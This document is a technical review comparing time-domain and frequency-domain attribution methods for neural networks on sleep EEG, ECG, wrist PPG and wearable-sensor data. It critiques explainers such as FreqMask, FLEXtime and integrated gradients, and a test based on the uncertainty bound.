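FreqMask, which Brüsch and colleagues built as a baseline, learns one weight for each DFT entry. It has the same prediction and sparsity terms as FLEXtime. It also uses Dynamask's penalty on jumps between neighbouring weights and Dynamask's method of replacing masked values with a moving average.

The moving average now runs over frequency and covers 21 entries, which for sleep is 0.7 Hz. Slow waves and spindles occupy broader ranges, so masking an entry in the middle of the range replaces its magnitude with the average of similar neighbours and leaves most of the band's power intact. Masking fully removes only components that stand out from their surroundings. Dynamask has the same weakness with slow tones in the time domain.

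The jump penalty is also far too large relative to the sparsity term. The sparsity term is an average, so it cannot exceed 0.9 when $r=0.1$. The jump term is a plain sum, so one isolated weight of 1 adds at least 2. Under the objective as written, a mask that keeps everything scores better than any mask with one full-height peak in the interior, at least when the network was confident to begin with.

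The actual masks look very different. FreqMask's sleep maps had a total variation of 42.29, compared with 35.21 for plain gradients, which have no smoothness penalty. Gradient descent evidently stopped far from the minimum, unless the code scales the terms differently from the published formula. The step size of 1 may be the cause. A weight larger than both its neighbours has a jump gradient of 2, so one step can move it from one end of the range to the other, and the next can move it back.

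### Planted bands

Brüsch and colleagues first compared the explainers on simulated data with known evidence. They divided the frequency axis into 32 equal regions and filled between one and ten of them, using 20 closely spaced sinusoids per region whose amplitudes formed a peak with gradual sides. As with the planted tones, each of the 16 classes was a different subset of four relevant regions. They trained a convolutional network on each of five sets of 10,000 series and tested the maps on 992 series per network. The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve:

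| Explainer | Area under the curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask | .10 | .73 | .22 |
| Gradient times input | .21 | .43 | .07 |
| Integrated gradients | .62 | .99 | .09 |
| FLEXtime | .90 | .86 | .84 |
| FreqRISE | .94 | .62 | .81 |

A random map would score roughly .06 if only the regions present in a series count as correct, or .125 if all four do, so FreqMask's .10 is close to chance. Its precision of .73 looks high only because the precision column averages over thresholds.

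The test suits FLEXtime because its filters and the planted regions both divide the axis into equal parts. Integrated gradients is at a disadvantage because it multiplies by the input, which gives low scores to the weak components at the sides of each peak. This partly explains its recall of .09, although a reader who saw only the peaks could still identify the right regions.

Deleting DFT components can't by itself explain FreqMask's failure, because FreqRISE also zeroes parts of the spectrum and did as well as FLEXtime (.94 against .90, with a standard error of .09 for FLEXtime). Learning a separate weight for each entry is probably harder than averaging over thousands of random masks, and the replacement values and the jump penalty make it harder still. Testing FreqMask with zeros as replacements and no jump penalty would help to separate these causes.

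### Faithfulness on six tasks

In real data, the frequencies that matter aren't known in advance, so Brüsch and colleagues used the insertion test with the top 10% of frequencies. Besides sleep staging, they applied it to the two AudioMNIST tasks, activity recognition from body-worn sensors, seizure detection, and the detection of abnormal heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram (ECG).

| Explainer | Speaker sex | Digit | Activity | Seizures | ECG | Sleep |
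|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frequencies | .606 | .207 | .245 | .819 | .811 | .289 |
| FreqMask | .795 | .557 | .845 | .861 | .888 | .619 |
| Integrated gradients | .970 | .604 | .814 | .937 | .715 | .714 |
| FreqRISE | .970 | .858 | .836 | .933 | .862 | .638 |
| FLEXtime | .968 | .907 | .854 | .928 | .868 | .746 |

FLEXtime is the most consistent method. On the sleep data, it clearly beats FreqMask, scoring .746 against .619, but it leads integrated gradients by only .032, with standard errors of about .02 for both methods. Integrated gradients uses a virtual inspection layer and needs no penalties or filterbank.

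FreqMask has the highest mean score on the ECG task, but its lead over FLEXtime, .888 against .868, is no larger than the standard error of either score. Random frequencies already score .811, which leaves little room to distinguish good maps from mediocre ones.

The comparison also slightly favours FLEXtime because of how Brüsch and colleagues chose its settings. They searched over the number of filters, their length and the threshold, and kept the combination that scored best on validation data for faithfulness at the 10% level, the same measure as in the table. FreqMask had only its threshold to tune, and integrated gradients had nothing to tune.

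Sparsity is a poor measure of explanation quality in these results. FreqMask had the lowest complexity on five of the six tasks. On digits, its entropy of 3.94 corresponds to about 50 equal scores, compared with 430 for FLEXtime. But FreqMask lost most of the evidence that FLEXtime kept, and Brüsch and colleagues conclude that digits need a more complex explanation.

### The maps for each stage

To see what the sleep network relies on in general, Brüsch and colleagues averaged the maps of all correctly classified epochs in one test set, separately for each stage. They did this for FLEXtime and for integrated gradients.

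For N3, both methods have a large peak near 2 Hz, the frequency of the slow waves. For N2, both have peaks near 3 and 13 Hz, with the second more prominent in the FLEXtime map. The 13 Hz peak matches the spindles and is unlikely to be just a copy of the spectrum. Batizi and Valavi found a bump at 12–14 Hz in the average spectra of both N3 and N2, 2.2 and 1.9 decibels above the surrounding frequencies, but Brüsch and colleagues describe a 13 Hz peak in the attribution maps only for N2. This makes sense because a classifier can identify N3 from slow waves alone.

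The 3 Hz peak is harder to interpret. K-complexes may well be the cause, since most of their energy is in the delta band, but a frequency map can't show whether the energy came from one large wave or from weak slow activity throughout the epoch. It also can't show when in the 30 seconds a K-complex occurred. A technician who wanted to check the map would have to look for a K-complex in the recording.

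Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022), in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, examined waveforms directly, using another network and the same EEG channel. They gave the network 30 first-layer filters, each two seconds long, to make the shapes it learned visible. They set parts of these filters to zero and measured how much the accuracy for each stage fell. For N2, a group of filters tuned to the spindle range mattered, but slow filters mattered more, and some of these had stretches that resembled K-complexes. This suggests that a network can use both of the technicians' signs for N2. However, zeroing part of a filter also changes its frequency response, so the experiment doesn't fully separate shape from frequency.

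The REM maps peak near 5 Hz for both methods, which fits the 2–6 Hz sawtooth waves. FLEXtime's map also peaks near 24 Hz. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that this second peak reflects beta activity, which can occur in REM sleep, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Batizi and Valavi's spectra, REM and N1 differ by at most 1.9 decibels anywhere between 0.5 and 30 Hz, and wakefulness has far more power around 24 Hz than REM does. Ellis and colleagues found that their network's accuracy on REM depended most on delta and theta.

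The 24 Hz band could still matter, for instance by ruling out deeper sleep. Filtering it out of REM epochs and seeing whether the predictions change would show whether it matters to this network. Brüsch and colleagues did a similar check on a spoken six, where FLEXtime had marked unexpected high frequencies, and found that the network still recognised the digit from the high frequencies alone.

### The missing alpha rhythm

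Alpha activity is the textbook sign of relaxed wakefulness, but neither method's map for the wake stage shows it. Brüsch and colleagues point out that electrodes at the back of the head record alpha best, whereas their channel is at the front. Batizi and Valavi agree that Fpz–Cz picks up alpha only weakly, so the electrode position plausibly explains why it is missing from the maps.

However, Brüsch and colleagues are wrong that the dataset has no other EEG channel. According to PhysioNet's *Sleep-EDF Database Expanded* (2013), the recordings also include Pz–Oz, towards the back of the head, and the technicians used both channels for scoring. One could therefore test the explanation by training the same network on Pz–Oz and checking for a peak at 8–13 Hz.

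Open eyes are another possible cause. The alpha rhythm fades when the eyes open, and the home recordings in Sleep-EDF last about 20 hours, during people's normal activities. If the waking epochs included much of the day, alpha would be rare in them on any channel. Many easy daytime epochs in the test set could also explain the network's high F1 score (.90, against .70 to .76 for Batizi and Valavi's networks), but so could a different way of averaging over stages.

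In either case the network has other evidence for wakefulness, including the broad rise above 15 Hz. When Ellis and colleagues removed single bands from their filters, accuracy on waking epochs hardly changed. They infer that the network used waveforms instead. It could equally be that several bands carried the same information, so losing any one made little difference.

### A smoother map

FLEXtime's standard objective has no smoothness penalty. In a further experiment on the sleep data, Brüsch and colleagues added the jump penalty from FreqMask:

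| | Without jump penalty | With jump penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 16.60 | 7.04 |
| Complexity | 5.44 | 5.38 |
| Faithfulness | .746 | .724 |

The example maps still mark regions at 12–14 Hz for N2, below 5 Hz for N3 and around 23 Hz for REM. There is less clutter between them, and Brüsch and colleagues find the maps easier to understand. Complexity barely changed, so the penalty mostly rearranged the importance instead of concentrating it.

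The drop in faithfulness is .022, about one standard error of either score. The two averages alone can't show whether the drop is consistent, but a comparison within each network could, since both versions explain the same networks. If the drop is real, it has at least two possible explanations.

Brüsch and colleagues suspect that the measure is at fault. It ranks single frequencies and keeps the top tenth, about 150 of 1,501, which probably favours sharp maps. In a smooth map, a whole band may have nearly equal scores, so the cutoff can fall at an arbitrary point within that band.

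It's also possible that the ragged map describes the individual epoch better. Much of the EEG resembles noise, and in a 30-second sample of noise the power varies randomly from one DFT entry to the next. Even averaged over the six or so entries in a FLEXtime band, it typically fluctuates by about 40%. A mask that can keep only a tenth of the axis best preserves the prediction by keeping bands where this epoch happens to have more energy, but the next epoch of the same stage will have its random peaks elsewhere. Smoothing removes these peaks and leaves the broad regions that recur across epochs, which are what a sleep researcher wants to know about.

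On that reading, losing .022 is a small sacrifice for a map of the stage. But smoothing would be harmful if the network relied on a narrow cue, such as electrical interference at one frequency that happened to be more common in some stages. With a weight of 1, marking a single band at full strength adds a penalty of about 2 for the jumps at its edges, so the mask would tend to fade the interference or spread it across neighboring frequencies. Someone checking a network for spurious cues should look at the unsmoothed map first.

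### Sleep maps over time

Since Brüsch and colleagues compared only frequency-domain explainers, their results don't show how badly a time-domain explainer would do on the same sleep networks.

*Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) applied five time-domain attribution methods to a sleep-staging network and compared each map with the envelope of the stage's typical frequency band, such as 12–15 Hz for N2. Integrated gradients matched the envelope best in every stage on Sleep-EDF, but its rank correlation was only .290 for N3, .204 for N2 and .092 for wakefulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

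The maps could be correct despite these low correlations. For a steady rhythm, a correct map from integrated gradients can rise and fall twice per cycle while the envelope stays level, so the correlation would be close to zero. The reference for N2 also covers only spindles, so highlighting a K-complex lowers a map's score. However, Sandhu and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives larger scores to larger samples, which could produce some correlation with an amplitude envelope regardless of what the network had learned.

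Individual time maps can be easy to read. In one N2 epoch, the highest scores fell near 5 and 25 seconds, at two visible spindle bursts, although Sandhu and colleagues chose this example for its high correlation. *Micro SleepNet* shows time maps that highlight spindles and K-complexes in N2 and most of the alpha rhythm in a waking epoch. *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* reports that its maps often marked convincing parts of an epoch but frequently missed K-complexes.

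Time maps are therefore useful in sleep staging, because some of the evidence consists of events that a technician can recognise on sight. For N2, the most useful map would mark 13 Hz activity at 5 seconds and a single slow wave at 12 seconds. FLEXtime can't provide the times, and Brüsch and colleagues leave combining the two domains to future work. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed an explainer that combines several time-frequency views of the same series.

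## Heartbeats and wearable heart-rate sensors

A cardiologist reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) by looking at the shape of individual beats, while a smartwatch uses a light sensor to find the rate of a repeating pulse, often while the wearer is moving. As these uses suggest, time maps broadly suit the ECG and frequency maps suit the watch, although a frequency map also revealed a problem with single heartbeats that had not shown up in a time map.

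### What a time map can mark in a heartbeat

A normal heartbeat starts with a small bump, the P wave, followed by a sharp spike, the QRS complex, and a broader bump, the T wave. Each occupies its own stretch of time, and doctors measure the intervals between them. The QT interval, for example, runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can be a sign of a dangerous rhythm. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) explain that the length of the QT interval alone is a poor guide to risk, and that much of the useful information is in the shape of the T wave.

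Time maps can mark these waves directly. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, 61.4% of the importance fell on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave and 14.2% on the T wave. Deleting the top 20% of features lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random map. Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, but the time maps in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* suggested that the downslope of the R wave, the tall peak of the QRS complex, helps to indicate it. A frequency map would have shown this poorly, because a brief, steep slope has a broad spectrum.

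Intervals and shapes are harder to check, because if a map marks the T wave, the network may be responding to its shape or to how late it ends. Hutchinson and colleagues tried to make this part of the heartbeat easier to read by giving the network an image of each beat, with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart. On beats from people with epilepsy, the network trained on coloured images had an area under the ROC curve of 0.903, against 0.719 for an identical network trained on plain ones. With colouring, seven of eight explainers also placed more of their scores in the QT region.

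These gains partly result from the experiment's design. The colours come from the same risk chart as the labels, so they give the network much of the answer, and they cover the region where the scores were supposed to fall. The experiment shows that the input format affects attribution maps, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses T waves as a cardiologist would.

### The mean of a heartbeat

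Vielhaben and colleagues used their virtual inspection layer on a convolutional network that sorts heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. Each beat fills a 1.5-second window, so neighbouring DFT entries are 0.67 Hz apart. For a correctly classified normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex. The time-frequency map also highlighted it, mostly around $k=10$, or 6.7 Hz, which is close to the broad 8 Hz peak of a normal QRS complex. Both maps suggested that the network relied on the relevant part of the beat.

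The plain frequency map assigned much of the relevance to $k=0$. A wave with zero cycles is constant, so its coefficient, $X[0]=\sum_n x[n]$, is $N$ times the signal's mean. Component 0 had the highest relevance in 44.3% of all test beats and in a larger share of normal beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use the mean, a spurious cue, instead of the features that cardiologists consider.

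A constant offset is the extreme case of evidence spread over time. Unlike a steady tone, it has no crests for a time map to mark. Its DFT has one non-zero entry, compared with two for the tone, so the bound $N_tN_f\ge N$ requires all $N$ samples to be non-zero.

In a real heartbeat, the offset is mixed with the waves, which makes the time map misleading. Suppose that a model computes only the mean, $F(x)=\tfrac1N\sum_n x[n]$. Its gradient is $1/N$ at every step, so gradient times input gives

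$$m_n = \frac{x[n]}{N}.$$

The time-domain map is a scaled copy of the heartbeat. If the resting level is 0.2 and the R wave peaks at 1, the peak scores five times as high as the resting level, and a cardiologist might reasonably conclude that the model detects QRS complexes. The frequency map has a single non-zero score, at component 0. A mask that replaces samples with a local average would also miss the cue, because averaging leaves a constant unchanged.

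The preprocessing may explain why the mean is informative. Vielhaben and colleagues followed *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018), which scales each 10-second stretch of the recording to run from 0 to 1, cuts out pieces 1.2 times as long as the typical interval between beats, and pads them with zeros to a fixed length of 1.5 seconds. A piece fills 1.2 seconds of that window at 60 beats per minute (BPM), but only 0.72 seconds at 100 BPM. If the average level within the piece is 0.25 in both cases, the mean of the whole window is 0.20 at 60 BPM and 0.12 at 100 BPM.

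The scaling also mixes in information from neighbouring beats. If the trace runs from −0.25 to 1 millivolt, a resting level of 0 millivolts is scaled to 0.2. One abnormal beat that dips to −1 millivolt raises that scaled value to 0.5 for every beat in the same 10 seconds. The mean can therefore carry information about the patient's heart rate and about other beats, though Vielhaben and colleagues don't establish where their cue came from.

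The figure of 44.3% may overstate how sensitive the network is to the offset, component 0. The scaled samples are never negative, so component 0 is the largest coefficient in every beat, and layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies by the coefficient. Every other component except the very fastest also shares its relevance with a mirror image. The offset could therefore get the highest score even if the network is only mildly sensitive to it. Vielhaben and colleagues directly tested whether the cue changes the predictions for the spoken zeros, but they report no such test for the heartbeats. One could add a small constant to each beat, or change the amount of padding, and count how many predictions change.

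Subtracting each window's mean and retraining might hide the problem without fixing it. The zeros in the padding become minus the mean, so a network can still use that value, but a frequency map gives component 0 no relevance because it is now always zero. Subtracting the resting level from each beat before padding would be safer.

### A pulse and a moving wrist

A smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with the amount of blood in the vessels. The result is a photoplethysmogram (PPG). Kechris and colleagues model a clean PPG, over a window short enough for the heart rate to stay constant, as

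$$x(t)=a_1\cos(2\pi\xi t+\phi)+a_2\cos(2\pi\cdot 2\xi\, t+\phi),\qquad a_1>a_2 .$$

Here $\xi$ is the heart rate in beats per second, and the second term is its harmonic at twice that frequency. A heart beating at 75 BPM produces components at 1.25 and 2.5 Hz. Wrist movement adds its own components.

The network they explain comes from *KID-PPG* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024). It estimates heart rate from eight-second windows, after a filter has used the watch's accelerometer to remove some of the noise caused by movement. *KID-PPG* reports an average error of 2.85 BPM on recordings of 15 people who walked, cycled, drove and did other everyday activities for about two hours each. That average excludes the 16% of windows in which the network's estimates were too uncertain.

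A network that estimates heart rate accurately isn't necessarily using the pulse. In the KID-PPG paper, Kechris and colleagues filtered the heart rate and its harmonics out of one person's recording, and two other networks still estimated the heart rate with average errors of 3.33 and 4.11 BPM. They suspect that these networks had learned shortcuts. Some of the pulse may also have survived the filtering. The filters they describe for training data remove bands 5 BPM wide, but an eight-second window can't separate frequencies less than about 7.5 BPM apart.

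A frequency map can help distinguish pulse from movement. Kechris and colleagues used cross-domain integrated gradients on two windows. In one, the network's estimate was off by 0.93 BPM, and the map marked the heart rate and its harmonic, with more weight on the heart rate. In the other, the estimate was off by 26.78 BPM, and the map marked frequencies unrelated to the heart. The time maps of the same windows couldn't show which source the network had used.

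Two chosen examples don't show how often such a map would reveal a bad estimate. They are also easy to interpret because a simultaneous ECG gave the true heart rate, which someone wearing only a watch doesn't have. Walking can also produce a pair of marks at $\xi$ and $2\xi$, because each arm usually swings once for every two steps. An engineer would need to compare the marked frequencies with the accelerometer's spectrum, and even that wouldn't separate a pulse of 105 BPM from a walking pace of 108 steps per minute.

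### Deleting three per cent of the features

Kechris and colleagues then deleted or kept the highest-scoring features and measured how far the estimate moved from the original one. The random rows use randomly chosen frequencies, and all values are average changes in BPM:

| | 3.125% of features | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting top frequencies | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
| Deleting top time steps | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
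| Deleting random frequencies | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| Keeping top frequencies | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Keeping top time steps | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Keeping random frequencies | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

Deleting the top 3% of frequencies moves the estimate almost eight times as far as deleting a random 3%, so the map finds frequencies the network depends on.

The gap between 66.39 and 10.13 is much weaker evidence against time maps. In a window of 256 samples, 3.125% is eight time steps, or a quarter of a second if the window lasts eight seconds. For a steady tone, the eight largest samples hold only about 6% of the energy. Eight DFT entries, counting mirror images, are four frequencies, which is enough to remove both components of the clean signal model and leave two for leakage. Each frequency spans the whole window, so deleting eight DFT entries can remove nearly the entire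 pulse, while deleting eight time steps leaves most of it. The table also lacks a row for random time steps, so it doesn't show how much better the time map is than chance.

KID-PPG's training may also account for part of the 66.39. To teach the network to recognise a missing pulse, KID-PPG filtered the heart frequencies out of some training windows and labelled them with random heart rates between 40 and 300 BPM. The best single guess for such a window is the average label, 170 BPM, and the labels have a standard deviation of about 75 BPM. For someone whose heart rate is 100 BPM, deleting the pulse should therefore move the estimate by about 70 BPM. The network would also output a large uncertainty, which the deletion scores don't include.

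The insertion results also favour frequencies, but the estimates remain far from the original. The difference is 37.98 BPM with only the top 3% of frequencies and 9.86 BPM with half of them, and even the smaller figure is more than three times the network's usual error. The network apparently needs more than two clean peaks, or it responds badly to the unfamiliar input. None of these tests measures whether the network relies on the heartbeat, since deleting a movement frequency could shift a bad estimate just as far.

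### Components with names

Someone using a frequency map has to know what each frequency means. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, split each signal into a few components that already have a medical or physical meaning:

| Sensor | Components |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | Average level, variability |
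| Sweat on the skin | Average level, slow changes, rapid responses |
| Skin temperature | Average level, rises, falls |
| Accelerometer | Average level, outlying movements, general activity |

As with a virtual inspection layer, the trained network stays as it is. Each component gets a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and gradient descent minimises

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i + 25\max\big(0,\ |M(x_w)-M(x)|-0.01\big),$$

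where $d$ is the number of components, $M(x)$ is the network's original output and $M(x_w)$ is its output for the reweighted recording. This is close to FLEXtime's objective, with named components instead of frequency bands. Average levels are measured relative to the training data, so removing one leaves a typical value instead of an impossible heart rate of zero.

Kuschel and colleagues first explained a network that distinguishes lying down from stepping exercise. It used 30-second windows from 14 people and was 99.0% accurate. Average heart rate had the highest importance, 0.52, followed by average sweat level at 0.14. Average heart rate is a constant offset, like the spurious cue in the heartbeats, but here it is good evidence because the signal is already a heart rate and its mean has a clear physical meaning.

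The second network detects epileptic seizures from 60-second windows, using data from 37 patients and 61 seizures. Its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 82.6% for a network trained on summary statistics. Outlying movements ranked first in importance (0.42) and average heart rate second (0.34), which makes sense because the seizures involved convulsions. Removing the most important component changed only 9.7% of the predictions, and removing the top six changed 38.2%, so the network seems to combine several signs.

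Removing the components marked as unimportant changed 0.2% of the predictions in the first task and none in the second. This mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. Dropping one of the eight components lowers the first term by 0.125, which offsets an output change of at most 0.015, so few predictions could change.

Named components can still reveal something unexpected. Average skin temperature scored 0.13 for seizures, although it has no established link to them. Kuschel and colleagues suggest that the score may reflect recording conditions, such as blankets covering patients' wrists in hospital. But a fixed list of components can't separate cues that share one. For example, rhythmic shaking and an irregular struggle with a blanket could both count as activity, and Kuschel and colleagues propose splitting that component in two. They also warn of confirmation bias if people include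 only the components they expect to matter.

### What people can do with these maps

A cardiologist can use a time map to find the marked wave in the ECG and judge whether it is abnormal. An engineer can use a frequency map to choose a band to filter out, then check whether the network's estimate changes. Named components may be easier to use for reviewing false alarms. In one of Kuschel and colleagues' examples, the network wrongly classified a minute without a seizure as a seizure, and the important components were heart rate and movement. A clinician might recognise exercise from that description without reading a waveform.

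User studies have mostly tested time-domain maps, with mixed results. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023), two physicians examined maps from a network that predicts sex from 10-second ECGs. They expected the map to mark the same part of every QRS complex, but it usually didn't. They found the maps unhelpful, and their confidence in the network fell. The network was only 74% accurate on the test set and the maps had limited resolution, so the time domain may not be the main problem. Storås and colleagues suggest using a single median beat instead, which would at least keep the highlighting from being spread over many copies of the same shape.

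*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) cites a usability study in which ECG maps scored about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. It also summarises *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 attribution methods on ECG networks. After a network was retrained from different starting weights, the old and new maps had average correlations of only 0.41 to 0.65, depending on the method. Some of that variation could reflect real differences between the networks, but it makes any single map harder to trust.

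Other clinicians have been more positive. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that written reports based on attribution scores increased their trust in a prediction. The survey didn't test whether the reports helped them notice wrong predictions, which matters more than trust. The 23 clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* valued explanations but didn't consider them essential if a system was accurate.

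No study appears to have tested whether clinicians or engineers make better decisions about heart signals with a frequency map than with a time map. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) asked 20 machine-learning students to compare explainers by ranking their explanations. Kuschel and colleagues compared their results with the medical literature and did not run a user study.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised studies in which some clinicians see only a prediction and others also see an explanation. For wrist sensors, a similar study could hide the true heart rate from engineers and ask them which estimates to discard, with a time map, a frequency map or no map. It should also include KID-PPG's uncertainty estimate, which already rejects many bad windows without anyone reading a map.

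## Series that carry both a local shape and a rhythm

A network can rely on a brief event and a steady rhythm at once, as sleep staging suggests. Rezaei and colleagues simulated this with two classes, each with its own 20-step shapelet and its own dominant frequency. The series may also contain decoy shapelets and a decoy frequency, which appear at random in both classes. Half of the training series contain only the class's shapelet and half only its frequency, so a network has to learn both to classify them all. The test series contain the shapelet, the frequency or both.

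A ResNet was trained on the time steps and explained with DeepLIFT. For a series with both a shapelet and a rhythm, the time map highlighted the shapelet and the frequency map highlighted the rhythm. Someone who saw only one map would think the network had used only one feature.

### Why the rhythm disappears from the time map

Suppose a series has 1,000 steps, and the shapelet and the rhythm each contribute 1 to the network's output. A time-domain attribution divides the shapelet's share among 20 steps, which get 0.05 each, and the rhythm's share among all 1,000, which get 0.001 on average and 0.002 at the crests. The rhythm is in the time map, but its crests are 25 times fainter than the shapelet, so they look like background on a colour scale that runs up to 0.05.

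In an attribution over frequencies, the rhythm has two entries of 0.5. The shapelet is 20 steps long, so its spectrum is about $1000/20=50$ entries wide, or 100 with the mirror images. Each of these entries gets about 0.01, one-fiftieth of the value of each rhythm entry.

Each feature shows up clearly only when the explainer works in the domain where that feature is compact.

### A search for a broken bound

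Rezaei and colleagues wanted an automatic way to tell when the two maps show different features. Their test uses the tolerant version of the uncertainty bound, which limits how compact a signal and its own DFT can both be. It works as follows:

1. Compute the time map, then compute the frequency map separately with the same explainer and a virtual inspection layer.
2. Take the absolute value of every score and scale each map so that its squared scores add up to 1.
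3. Choose a cutoff for each map. Let $N_t$ and $N_f$ be the numbers of scores above the cutoffs, and let $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_f$ be the square roots of the energy in the remaining scores.
4. If $\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_f<1$, check whether $N_tN_f < N(1-\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_f)^2$. If so, the maps violate the bound.
5. Repeat for other pairs of cutoffs, up to $N^2$ of them, and stop at the first violation.

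In the 1,000-step example, cutoffs that keep the shapelet's 20 steps and the rhythm's two frequencies give $\varepsilon_t\approx0.17$ and $\varepsilon_f\approx0.14$. The product of the two counts is 40, below the bound's minimum of about 480, so the test reports a violation.

Rezaei and colleagues treat a violation as proof that the maps highlight different features, in which case a user should see both. They rightly consider the absence of a violation inconclusive. If the same shapelet and rhythm were in a series of 200 steps, the bound would require a product of only about 29, so 40 would satisfy it even though the maps would still show different features.

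### How often the test fires

The test covered five networks and seven explainers. The percentages below are for series with both the shapelet and the rhythm, series with only the shapelet, and series with only the rhythm. Each cell shows a separate percentage for each of the two classes.

| Network | DeepLIFT: both | Shapelet | Rhythm | Integrated gradients: both | Shapelet | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
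| Fully connected | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| ResNet | 76, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 40, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| InceptionTime | 78, 8 | 42, 44 | 6, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| TCN | – | – | – | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Transformer | 8, 10 | 0, 6 | 24, 14 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 14, 8 |

A perfect test for mixed evidence would give values near 100 in the "both" columns and near 0 in the others. Averaged over networks and classes, DeepLIFT gives violations in 22.5% of the mixed series and about 9% of the others, and integrated gradients gives them in about 6% and 2%. Violations are more common when both features are present, but the test misses most mixed series.

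Some of the misses came from the model rather than the test. The transformer classified only 38% of one class's shapelet-only series correctly and 78% of the other's, so it had hardly learned the shapelets. The fully connected network is a better example of the test missing something. DeepLIFT gave no violations for it, even though it classified 90% of one class's shapelet-only series correctly, 100% of the other's, and every rhythm-only series.

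Rezaei and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of the features. The fully connected network's average output for the correct class was about 3 with the rhythm alone and about 0.9 with the shapelet alone, so the rhythm could obscure the shapelet even in the time map. For the ResNet class with 76% violations, the two outputs were much closer, at 0.77 and 0.59.

Strength can't be the whole explanation. In the ResNet's other class, the outputs were still fairly balanced, at 2.75 and 1.70, but DeepLIFT gave no violations. In the 1,000-step example, the rhythm would have to contribute more than eight times as much as the shapelet for the test to miss the difference, though a smaller imbalance would be enough in a much shorter series. For one class of mixed series with InceptionTime, DeepLIFT gave 78% violations and integrated gradients gave none on the same network and series.

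InceptionTime also had violations in over 40% of the shapelet-only series with DeepLIFT. In one of these, the frequency map peaked at the decoy frequency. To find out why, Rezaei and colleagues measured the networks' responses without an explainer, by feeding them single sine waves of varying frequency and amplitude. The convolutional networks did not separate the two properties, so a weak fast wave could have the same effect as a strong slow one. A decoy of the right strength could therefore push the network towards a class, and a map that marked it would be correct even though it doesn't match the simulation's answer key.

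### One feature can break the bound

Most explainers multiply by the input or compare it with a baseline, so their time and frequency maps are not a Fourier pair. A violation confirms only this known fact, so it is not enough to infer two different features.

The linear detector for a 50 Hz hum is a counterexample. If the hum sounds only during the first tenth of a 1,000-step recording, integrated gradients marks at most 100 time steps and exactly two frequencies. The product is at most 200, well below 1,000, so the maps violate the bound. But the recording contains only one hum, and the detector responds to nothing else. One map gives the hum's timing and the other its frequency. The proof therefore fails, but the practical advice still holds because a user would benefit from seeing both maps.

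Plain gradients have the opposite problem. They can't violate the bound, however many features a network uses, because their time and frequency maps do have the magnitudes of a Fourier pair. This is why Saliency, an explainer that uses plain gradients, scored 0% on every network and dataset. The result follows from the chain rule and holds for any differentiable network. Rezaei and colleagues come close to this explanation when they speculate that the lack of a baseline is responsible.

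LIME fails for a different reason. Its default settings keep only a few entries in any domain, which led to violations in 64–100% of the series that contained only one kind of feature. In the time domain, a single LIME map of a rhythm marks a few arbitrary steps, which Rezaei and colleagues call very misleading. They suggest running LIME many times with different random seeds and adding up the maps. In the one series they tested this way, 100 runs recovered the whole sine wave in the time domain, removed stray frequencies, and eliminated the violation. They otherwise set LIME's results aside.

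The network's outputs for shapelet-only and rhythm-only series are better evidence than any violation rate that it uses both features, because they come from changing the input and don't depend on an explainer.

### Forecasts and the last value

On real data, violations were most common in forecasting. With integrated gradients, the percentages were:

| Data | Fully connected | ResNet | InceptionTime | TCN |
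|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise (FordA) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart and breathing signals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Brightness of stars | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Air temperature, forecast | 1 | 45 | 21 | 32 |
| Stock price, forecast | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| City traffic, forecast | 79 | 58 | 55 | 0 |
| Pedestrian counts, forecast | 11 | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| Electricity demand, forecast | 58 | 95 | 84 | 39 |

Rezaei and colleagues show examples from temperature and pedestrian counts in which the time map highlights the last step and the frequency map highlights a particular frequency. They conclude that the network uses both the latest value and a seasonal pattern. This is plausible, but a much simpler model would produce the same maps.

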